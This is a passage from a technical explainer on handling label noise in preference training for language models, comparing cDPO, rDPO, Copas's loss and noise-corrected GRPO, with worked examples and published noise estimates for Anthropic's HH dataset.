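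$$\hat\varepsilon_k = \frac{N_k\hat\varepsilon_0 + \text{contradicting labels seen so far}}{N_k + \text{pairs seen so far}}.$$

Suppose a confidence band's smoothing value starts at 0.1 with a weight of 100 pairs. If labels contradict the model's predictions on 120 of the next 400 pairs in that band, the value rises to $(10+120)/500 = 0.26$. This adds almost no computation, because training already produces the predictions. Early in training, most predictions are close to 50%, so the team gave the lower-confidence bands larger starting weights to keep their smoothing values from changing much faster than the others.

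For a model with accurate confidence levels, this procedure estimates the minority share, not the disagreement rate. Huang and colleagues justify the choice with an experiment on logistic regression, a much simpler model, using artificial data with 20 to 500 input features. Smoothing by the minority share gave a lower average loss on new data than smoothing by $2p^*(1-p^*)$ or not smoothing, while $2p^*(1-p^*)$ gave the most consistent results across training samples. Some of the advantage of smoothing may come from extra information, because the smoothed versions used the true $p^*$ of every example and ordinary training did not.

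Confidence-aware smoothing doesn't correct for flipped labels either. Huang and colleagues show that, with enough data, its prediction for the better response converges to $1-2p^*(1-p^*)$, the probability that two annotators agree. For a pair with $p^* = 0.9$, the prediction is 0.82 without flips. If 20% of labels are flipped, the share of recorded labels favoring the better response falls to 0.74 and the prediction to 0.62, slightly lower than under cDPO with the correct flip rate.

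Setting the smoothing value by confidence band also does little to reduce the influence of a suspicious label. Suppose the model is 95% confident in one response, the recorded label names the other, and labels in that band contradict the model 10% of the time, giving a smoothing value of 0.10. The push towards the recorded label is still $1-0.05-0.10 = 0.85$, compared with 0.95 under plain DPO. The reduction is largest for pairs where the model is nearly undecided, because the smoothing value is highest there.

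To test the method on language models, the team trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. They compared the method with DPO at a fixed smoothing value, which was also the method's starting value. For both models, GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM each rated the new method's responses higher more often than DPO's. The new method also did better at all three smoothing values they tried on Zephyr-7B. The paper lists these as 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which presumably means $1-\hat\varepsilon$, or smoothing of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

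The starting value had little effect on the new method's results. The method's main attraction for a developer is that training corrects a poor first guess. The evidence that it copes with wrong labels is much weaker. The team didn't deliberately flip any labels, and the paper shows the win rates only as bar charts, without figures or margins of error. They also trained Starchat2-15B on the data twice. By the second pass, the model has already learned from every label, so contradictions would be rarer than on new pairs and the smoothing values would be too low.

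### Defaults and rules of thumb

Most developers choose a value with much less calculation. The default is still 0 in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for TRL. For rDPO, the value must be below 0.5, and the documentation now defines it as the probability that a label is flipped. It gives 0.1 as a typical value, citing the paper that introduced rDPO. For EXO, another loss that uses the same setting, the documentation recommends 0.001, so a value copied from one loss to the other could be wrong by a factor of 100.

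cDPO is no longer on the list of losses. In the 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a user got cDPO by keeping the default loss and setting the smoothing value above 0. The current documentation mentions the setting only for rDPO and EXO, so a developer who follows an older tutorial should check that it still has an effect with the default loss. Switching to rDPO and keeping the old number isn't equivalent. With 20% flips and a setting of 0.2, cDPO aims at 0.64 in the running example, while rDPO aims at 0.9.

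PyTorch based its DPO loss on TRL's code and also sets label smoothing to 0 by default, so the two defaults aren't independent judgments about typical data.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but it cites no source and presents no data for the claim. The advice is about rDPO, where the value stands for a flip rate.

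The upper end of the 5% to 20% range is plausible for flip rates. If every pair had one clear answer, flip rates of 5% and 20% would produce agreement rates of about 90% and 68%, and most published agreement rates for two-way human choices fall between those figures. But a flip rate converted from an agreement rate is only an upper bound, so the true rates could be below 5%.

For cDPO, Roitman's range of smoothing values corresponds to margin limits between 2.9 and 1.4. Setting the smoothing value to $1-A$ would put it above 0.2, outside the range, for most published agreement rates $A$. If the model learns from many similar pairs, the best value would be much closer to 0. The range is a reasonable place to start a search, but there is little reason to expect the best value for cDPO to fall inside it.

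### cDPO and DPO on noisy labels

The comparison in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) may be weaker evidence against cDPO than it first appears. The team trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. They added noise at rates of 10% to 30% and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's plan to one by the much larger PaLM 2-L. Before preference training, the small model won 47.7% of these comparisons.

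| Injected noise | DPO, binary labels with flips | cDPO, soft labels with flips | cDPO, soft labels averaged over possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | – |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 71.9% |

cDPO was between 8 and 10 points behind at every noise level, but the two methods learned from different labels. DPO received only the name of the preferred response. cDPO received a soft label, an estimate of the preference probability such as 0.7, which PaLM 2-L produced separately for each pair. To add noise, the researchers either reversed a share of these estimates or moved all of them towards 0.5 by the amount that random flips would on average.

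The experiment therefore doesn't test a fixed value of $\hat\varepsilon$ like the one a developer enters in TRL. Most of cDPO's gap with DPO also did not come from the injected noise, since cDPO was already 7 points behind without it. When noise rose from zero to 30%, DPO lost 3.6 points and cDPO lost 5.3 or 4.1, depending on how the researchers added the noise. They ran each setting once and tested on 861 prompts, so differences of a point or two are too small to interpret.

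The margin limit is a likely reason for the gap. With a soft label of 0.7, cDPO stops increasing the margin at 0.85, while DPO keeps increasing it. When the researchers removed all pairs with soft labels of 0.8 or higher, no remaining pair had a limit above 1.4. Without injected noise, cDPO's win rate on this reduced dataset was 68.6%, against 84.8% for DPO. On the original summarization and harmlessness pairs, where many more soft labels were close to 1, the two methods' win rates differed by no more than half a point.

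cDPO predicted preferences better than DPO, especially on pairs unlike the training data. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% when the comparison was with GPT-4's plans. The paper gives a related explanation for why a model that predicts preferences accurately may still write worse responses. In its experiments, the model always chose the most probable next word, so a response that was common before training could remain the most likely one even after the model had learned that people preferred another. DPO exaggerates the difference in reward, which helps the preferred response become more likely than the common one.

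A lower $\beta$ might have allowed cDPO to do the same, because it permits a larger change in log-probabilities for the same margin. The team used $\beta=0.1$ for both methods on the planning task. They report results at several values of $\beta$ for DPO, which did best at 0.1, but report no other values for cDPO. So the comparison may partly measure how far each model moved from its starting point.

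The team's own method, GDPO, multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p-1$, where $\hat p$ is the soft label. A soft label of 0.5 then has no effect, whereas cDPO pushes the two rewards together. GDPO also does not limit the margin for labels above 0.5. Trained on soft labels with flips, it had win rates of 84.3%, 82.8% and 81.1% at the three noise levels, slightly above DPO's. The soft labels were therefore not harmful in themselves, although cDPO had poor results with the same labels.

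## Correcting for a known flip rate, and the cost of a wrong one

In the example with $p^*=0.9$ and 20% of labels flipped, cDPO's target is only 0.64, even with the correct flip rate. Robust DPO (rDPO) uses the same rate to recover the original preference of 0.9. The rate must be accurate, and overestimating it does more damage than underestimating it.

### How the flips cancel

Chowdhury and colleagues built rDPO on a correction that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues had published in 2013 for classifiers trained on mislabelled data. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as recorded, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed. The rDPO loss is

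$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \hat\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

To check that flips cancel, suppose the assumed rate is right, and let $m$ be the margin in favour of the response that a slip-free annotator chose. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the record is reversed and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)$. The average is

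$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon\big]\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m).$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $\ell(m)$, the DPO loss on the clean label. For a pair with a margin of 0.5 and a flip rate of 20%, the rDPO loss is 0.31 if the record is correct and 1.14 if it is reversed. The weighted average is $0.8\times0.31+0.2\times1.14=0.47$, which equals the DPO loss without flips.

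Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, both corrected losses have a simpler form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = \ell(m) + \hat\varepsilon\,m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,m.$$

cDPO is DPO with a penalty on large margins, and rDPO is DPO with a bonus for them. The two methods therefore move the model in opposite directions from plain DPO, although both take a number that developers call the noise rate.

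Papers sometimes confuse cDPO and rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the cDPO loss under rDPO's name, with a plus sign between the two terms and no denominator, and describes it as similar to label smoothing. If the experiments used the printed formula, the baseline labeled rDPO was cDPO. *ROPO* classes both methods as label smoothing. Roitman prints the rDPO loss correctly. A developer can tell which loss a library implements from the sign of the second term, which is plus in cDPO and minus in rDPO.

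The bonus makes every update stronger, including those from flipped labels. For the example pair with a margin of 0.5, rDPO with $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ raises DPO's push from 0.38 to 0.50 for a correct label and from 0.62 to 0.75 for a flipped one. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label moves the model in the wrong direction faster under rDPO than under DPO. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. Averaged over many similar pairs, flips lower DPO's push by $\varepsilon$, and rDPO's extra push adds exactly that amount back.

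### What the correction achieves at the right rate

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible. For a simplified class of models trained on varied enough responses, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of preference pairs. At a 20% flip rate, the limit is 1.7 times as high as for DPO on clean labels, and at 40% it is five times as high. To bring it back down, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor that Im and Li found for ordinary training on flipped labels. rDPO therefore removes the bias that flips cause, but it can't restore the information they destroyed.

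The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because the limit then contains an extra term that more data does not remove. The guarantee also assumes that the model's weights and margins stay within fixed bounds, which rDPO does not enforce.

The main test used the openings of IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. The team treated these scores as the truth and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1. They then reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps. The table shows the average sentiment score of reviews from the trained models.

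| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels throughout. The spread of the scores suggests that the other methods failed on a minority of reviews. DPO's final scores had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what one would expect if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the other 12% scored 0.

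The same correction also works when training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with label smoothing, and 0.78 with neither. Smoothing helped in this setting, though it hurt DPO.

The researchers had set the flip rate themselves, so they could give rDPO the right value. Too high a value would also do less harm here than in most tasks. Every pair had one correct answer, so $p^*=1$ and the ideal margin is unlimited even at the right rate, and a model that goes too far only writes more positive reviews.

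In a harder test, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed, and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means the flips did no harm.

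| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Share of DPO's shortfall that rDPO recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 59% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 35% |

The first recovery figure is imprecise, because the shortfall was only four points and repeated runs differed by about one. Still, the decline fits the theory, because as flips become more common, the corrected loss stays correct on average but varies more from label to label. Its standard deviation for a pair with margin $m$ is $m\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.4 times the margin at 10% flips and 1.1 times at 30%.

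rDPO's advantage did not come from ranking responses better. On clean test pairs, average accuracy across the three flip rates was 64.6% for rDPO, 65.2% for DPO and 66.2% for cDPO, the reverse of their order by win rate. The likelier source is the size of the margins. All these models still had room to move, since DPO on clean labels improved from 37.8% after one pass through the data to 50% after two, and rDPO moves a model further in the same number of steps. Some of its gain might therefore have appeared on clean labels too. Running rDPO with a positive rate on the unflipped data would show how much.

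After one pass, rDPO and DPO averaged nearly the same, at 30.4% and 30.0%. When all margins are 0, rDPO's gradient on every pair is DPO's multiplied by $1/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in scale, so the correction begins to matter only once the margins have grown.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

The effect of a wrong rate follows from the same algebra. Suppose a model sees many labels on similar pairs, and a share $\tilde p$ of them favours the first response. The average rDPO loss is

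$$\frac{\tilde p-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) + \frac{1-\tilde p-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,\ell(-m).$$

The two weights add up to 1, so this is DPO's average loss on data in which the share favouring the first response is

$$q = \frac{\tilde p-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

If $q$ is between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest where the model's predicted probability equals $q$. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is larger than $1-\tilde p$, the weight on $\ell(-m)$ is negative, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and there is no finite solution. There is also no finite solution when $\hat\varepsilon$ equals $1-\tilde p$, because the target probability is 1.

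In the running example, with $p^*=0.9$ and a true flip rate of 0.2, the recorded share is $\tilde p=0.74$. An assumed flip rate of 0.1 gives a target of 0.80, the correct rate of 0.2 gives 0.90, and 0.25 gives 0.98. If the assumed rate is 0.26 or higher, the margin grows without limit. The next table gives the margins at which rDPO settles for this example and for pairs that are closer or more clear-cut, all with a true flip rate of 0.2.

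| Assumed rate $\hat\varepsilon$ | $p^*=0.6$ | $p^*=0.9$ | $p^*=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 | no limit |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | no limit | no limit |

Underestimating the flip rate moves the result back towards plain DPO, so at worst the correction has no effect. The error from overestimating it has no such limit. For $p^*=0.9$, a guess that is 0.05 too low makes the margin 0.5 too small, while one that is 0.05 too high makes it 1.7 too large.

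A developer can overestimate the flip rate by up to $(1-2\varepsilon)(1-p^*)$ before a pair loses its finite solution. With 20% flips, that margin is 0.24 for a 60:40 pair, 0.06 for a 90:10 pair and 0.006 for a 99:1 pair. Any overestimate therefore leaves some pairs without a finite solution if the dataset contains clear enough ones.

When stated in terms of the recorded labels, the cutoff doesn't depend on the true flip rate. At $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$, which Hugging Face's documentation calls typical, there is no finite solution for pairs on which 90% or more of the recorded labels would agree. At 0.2, the top of Roitman's recommended range, the cutoff is 80%.

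Flip rates estimated from agreement rates tend to be too high, which is the harmful direction. The upper bound of 16% on the InstructGPT training contractors' flip rate assumes that careful annotators never disagree. If every pair were instead equally contested, the contractors' recorded labels would split 84:16 on each pair. With a flip rate of 0.16, rDPO would treat all the minority labels as mistakes, so the target would become 1 and no pair would have a finite solution. If pairs vary in difficulty, the closer ones still have a finite solution but the clearer ones do not.

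Using the disagreement rate, $1-A$, as the flip rate is worse, although it can suit cDPO. The disagreement rate for the same contractors is 0.27, and with that value rDPO would have no limit for any pair with a recorded split wider than 73:27.

### Why the ranking survives and the model can still suffer

A wrong rate doesn't change which response wins, at least in the ideal case of unlimited labels and a model that can fit each kind of pair separately. Substituting the formula for $\tilde p$ gives

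$$2q-1 = \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,(2p^*-1).$$

The fraction is positive as long as both rates are below one half, so the trained model ranks the first response higher whenever careful annotators favour it, and its margin never shrinks as their preference gets clearer. *ROPO* states that rDPO tolerates noise only when the assumed rate exactly equals the true one. An exact rate is necessary to recover $p^*$, but the claim is too strong as a practical warning, because the ranking can be correct without one and a slightly low guess does little damage.

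The size of the margin matters because it keeps a DPO-trained model near its starting point. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3.9 means a change of 39 in the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. A model can produce this change by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, without making the preferred one more likely. It may then shift probability to responses that no annotator has judged.

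Real models also use the same weights for all pairs. Ordinarily, a pair stops influencing the weights once the model reaches that pair's target. Pairs without a finite target never stop, so clear-cut pairs keep changing weights that the close calls also depend on. This can change even the ranking of other pairs.

### A push that never fades

Everything so far assumes that the model averages over many labels, but it may memorise individual pairs instead. For a single pair, the strength of rDPO's push towards the recorded label is

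$$\sigma(-m) + \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is DPO's push, which fades as the margin grows, and the second is the constant $\hat\varepsilon/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. The total push therefore never falls below this constant, however large the margin is and even if the assumed rate is exactly right.

| Assumed rate | Push at a margin of 0 | Lowest possible push | Lowest as a share of the starting push |
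|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 80% |

Plain DPO also has no finite solution for a single label, but its gradient soon becomes negligible as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.007 for DPO and 0.34 for rDPO with $\hat\varepsilon=0.2$, about 50 times as large.

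When similar pairs share the same weights, the constant cancels the flips, because correct and reversed labels push those weights in opposite directions. A model that has memorised its pairs can fit both kinds of label, so nothing cancels. Its margin keeps growing on every pair, in the wrong direction on the flipped ones, and the number of training steps and the learning rate determine how large the margins get. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof excludes this outcome by assuming bounded margins, and their sentiment experiment made it unlikely by training for less than two passes through the data.

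The constant also makes the training loss hard to interpret. Unlike DPO's loss, rDPO's can be negative. With $\hat\varepsilon=0.2$, the loss on a pair drops below zero once its margin exceeds about 1, and it has no lower limit. A negative loss is normal and is little indication of whether training is going well. Comparing rDPO losses at different assumed rates would usually favour the highest rate, regardless of label quality.

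Another loss takes the same rate without this constant push. It treats the recorded label as the outcome of a preference followed by a possible flip, and uses the probability of that outcome directly:

$$-\log\big[(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\hat\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Luo and colleagues trace this loss to Copas (1988). Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased, since its average value under flips differs from the clean DPO loss. This bias matters little in practice, because with many labels the loss is lowest at the same $q$ that rDPO aims at, so at the correct rate it also recovers $p^*$. Its gradient shrinks when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the label. If a label contradicts a margin of 5, the gradient with $\hat\varepsilon=0.2$ has size 0.02, compared with 1.33 under rDPO. The disadvantage is that a model that is confidently wrong about a pair learns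 little from a correct label on it.

### Evidence from tests with a wrong rate

The clearest experimental evidence on assuming too high a flip rate comes from simulations by Luo and colleagues. They replaced the language model with a linear model in which each pair has between 10 and 50 numerical features and the true weights are known. A very weak penalty on large weights kept the solutions finite. Error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights.

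| Labels reversed at random | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Copas's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

When no labels were flipped, the three corrected losses still had to assume a positive flip rate, and rDPO's error was nearly three times DPO's. That increase of 0.28 is slightly larger than the amount by which rDPO reduced DPO's error when 20% of the labels were wrong. Copas's loss did better than rDPO in every row, and by the most where the assumed rate was wrong.

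The comparison makes rDPO look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose each method's rate by testing several values on pairs with clean labels, which a developer with noisy data doesn't have. A careless guess could have produced a much larger error.

The simulations also support the claim that random flips preserve the ranking. With random flips, the angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, averaged 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO, so the correction changed only the scale of the weights. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the responses and the features had a lopsided distribution, the angle was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, so correcting for random flips did not reduce the error that changes rankings.

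Results for language models are less direct. *ROPO* compares rDPO with DPO on three datasets, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives rDPO's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | −3.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | −0.6 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
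| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −2.7 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | −1.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | −2.0 | +6.6 | +10.8 |

rDPO was behind in all six cases without added flips and ahead in all six at 40%. Since rDPO with an assumed rate of zero is identical to DPO, the first column probably shows the cost of assuming noise that wasn't there. Many of the differences are too small to interpret individually, and the first one compares rDPO with a previously published DPO model instead of a new run.

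The loss in the first column is at most a few points, far less than the collapse that unlimited margins might suggest. Short training is a likely reason, since a model that stops after one to three passes may never reach the margins at which the lack of a finite solution matters. The original labels also contain some errors, so the true flip rate was probably not zero.

### Where a wrong rate changes only the scale

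In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) use the same 2013 correction in a setting where a wrong flip rate does less harm. They train models on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a problem and an automatic scorer gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

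The scorer accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward the scorer gave. Its average is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average then removes the $\rho^+$ in the numerator, because it is the same for every answer. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that makes no further adjustment, only the factor $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$ remains.

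El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a wrong estimate affects their guarantee only by rescaling the objective. Training does not switch from encouraging an answer to discouraging it, provided the estimated rates add up to less than 1. rDPO is more sensitive to a wrong estimate because its loss balances opposing labels at a particular margin, and that margin depends on the assumed rate.

The scale still has an effect. Training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, so doubling the reward term is equivalent to halving the penalty and doubling the learning rate. When all problems share a single pair of flip rates, as in the experiments, a developer could achieve the same effect as the correction in Dr. GRPO by adjusting those two settings.

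The reported gains may not come from noise correction alone. With one reward model, the correction multiplied the reward term by 1.7 and raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the same model trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler explanation is that the original reward term was too small relative to the penalty, and any increase in it would have helped.

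Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any constant factor. The correction alone should then change nothing, so the team adds an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. With one scorer, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with the correction alone. These two versions are mathematically equivalent, so the 3.7-point drop probably reflects chance differences between runs. Gains of two or three points elsewhere in the study are therefore weak evidence.

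El Mansouri and colleagues could measure the scorer's error rates because the problems have known answers. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted the scorer's mistakes on about 750 correct solutions and 750 altered ones. Altered solutions may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own errors, which would bias the count. Even without this bias, their formula guarantees only that the scale is within 18% to 24% of the true value, depending on the scorer.

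In Dr. GRPO, underestimating $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ by 24% makes the reward term about 30% too strong. The same relative error in rDPO's $1-2\hat\varepsilon$ would turn a true flip rate of 0.20 into an assumed rate of 0.27. The 90:10 pairs in the running example have no finite solution once the assumed rate reaches 0.26. A developer with preference pairs usually lacks the answer key needed to estimate the flip rate even that accurately.

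## Several noise estimates for one dataset

A developer without an answer key may look for a published noise estimate. Estimates for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data, a widely used public preference dataset, range from 7% to 39%, mainly because research teams counted different things.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the data from crowdworkers who chatted with Anthropic's models. The crowdworkers saw two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The batches add up to about 162,000 comparisons.

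### Crowdworkers and researchers

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs. If the researchers never made a mistake, about 37% of the crowdworkers' labels would be wrong. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each group's error rate would be about 25%.

Both estimates come from about 320 pairs, so with sampling error alone, the second could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Bai and colleagues also suspect this was a poor sample, because their preference models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Agreement across the whole dataset was probably higher than 63%.

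Some of the disagreement may not reflect mistakes, because the crowdworker had written the questions and knew what answer they wanted, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. But the team had already dropped every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which removed many close calls. The team selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and didn't check their labels. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied 80% of the data, so one person's misunderstanding could affect thousands of labels.

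The largest preference model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Random mistakes would explain this, because they partly cancel out in training.

### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH data, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward and averaged the difference across the ten models. This average, which they call preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models gave a higher average reward to the response the crowdworker had rejected.

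To check the method, the team sorted held-out pairs by preference strength and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 95.6% of those with the highest. Preference strength therefore predicts well which labels a second judge would reject. But many pairs with a slightly negative strength are toss-ups. In one pair with a strength of almost zero, a user wants a running routine and both responses ask what kind.

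The team then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the labels were wrong.

Honest minority votes would give the same result. Suppose that nobody mislabels a pair by accident and that careful people split 75:25 on every pair. Ideal reward models would learn the majority's preference and contradict 25% of the labels. A model trained only on that 25% would learn the opposite of what most people want, and reversing those labels would fix this. The experiment shows that the ten models can predict typical preferences, but the flip rate could still be zero.

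The 25% isn't a reliable count of minority votes either. The models had trained on the pairs they were judging, so memorisation would lower the figure. The models would also make mistakes, which would raise it, and they would have learned any bias that the crowdworkers shared.

### Eight reward models from outside

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the memorisation problem by using eight existing reward models with high scores on RewardBench. The table shows how many of the eight agreed with the HH labels.

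| Part of the dataset | None | 1–3 | 4–7 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.8% | 14.2% | 36.6% | 42.4% |
| Harmlessness | 8.0% | 30.9% | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| Total | 7.1% | 18.7% | 37.2% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee contradicted the label on 25.8% of pairs overall, with rates of 21% for helpfulness and 39% for harmlessness. To find out why, three people relabelled 40 pairs from each of the four agreement groups and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

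The researchers found some obvious mistakes in the labels. One user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred a response that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys. None of the eight reward models agreed with that label. Among the labels that all eight models and most of the annotators rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabelling.

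Mislabelling was much rarer where the new annotators disagreed with each other, accounting for 2% of the causes. Subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94%. In the harmlessness part, the annotators often called both responses bad. The original crowdworkers didn't have that option and may have chosen almost at random.

Yeh and colleagues later write that 64% of human mistakes occur in the group that no model agreed with. But in their data, 64% is the share of examined cases in that group that were mistakes, and we can't tell from it how many mistakes the other groups contain. Mislabelled pairs in this group make up at most 64% of 7.1%, or 4.6% of the dataset.

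The same data allow a rough estimate of the flip rate. The eight models were unanimous on 44.2% of pairs, including 7.1% where they all disagreed with the label. If careful people would all side with the models on the unanimous pairs, every label the models disagreed with is a flip, and the flip rate on these pairs is 7.1/44.2, or 16%. If only 64% of those labels are mistakes, the rate falls to about 10%.

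This estimate uses at most 40 relabelled pairs and assumes that the clear pairs have the same flip rate as the rest. Reward models can also all agree when people don't, or share a mistake, as Kohli's panels of language models did. Still, this is the only estimate here meant to separate slips from differences in judgement.

### How confident learning works

The highest figure, 38.97%, comes from the software package Cleanlab. It uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for finding mislabelled examples in datasets such as collections of photographs. The method assumes that each example has one true class, and that the chance of mislabelling it depends only on that class. It has six steps:

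1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each class $j$, average the predicted probability of $j$ over the examples labelled $j$. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
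4. Count how many examples with recorded label $i$ appear to belong to class $j$. The table of these counts is called the confident joint.
5. Rescale the counts for each recorded label so that they add up to the number of examples with that label. The entries where $i$ and $j$ differ then estimate how many labels are wrong.
6. Remove the likely errors and train again, with extra weight on classes that lost many examples.

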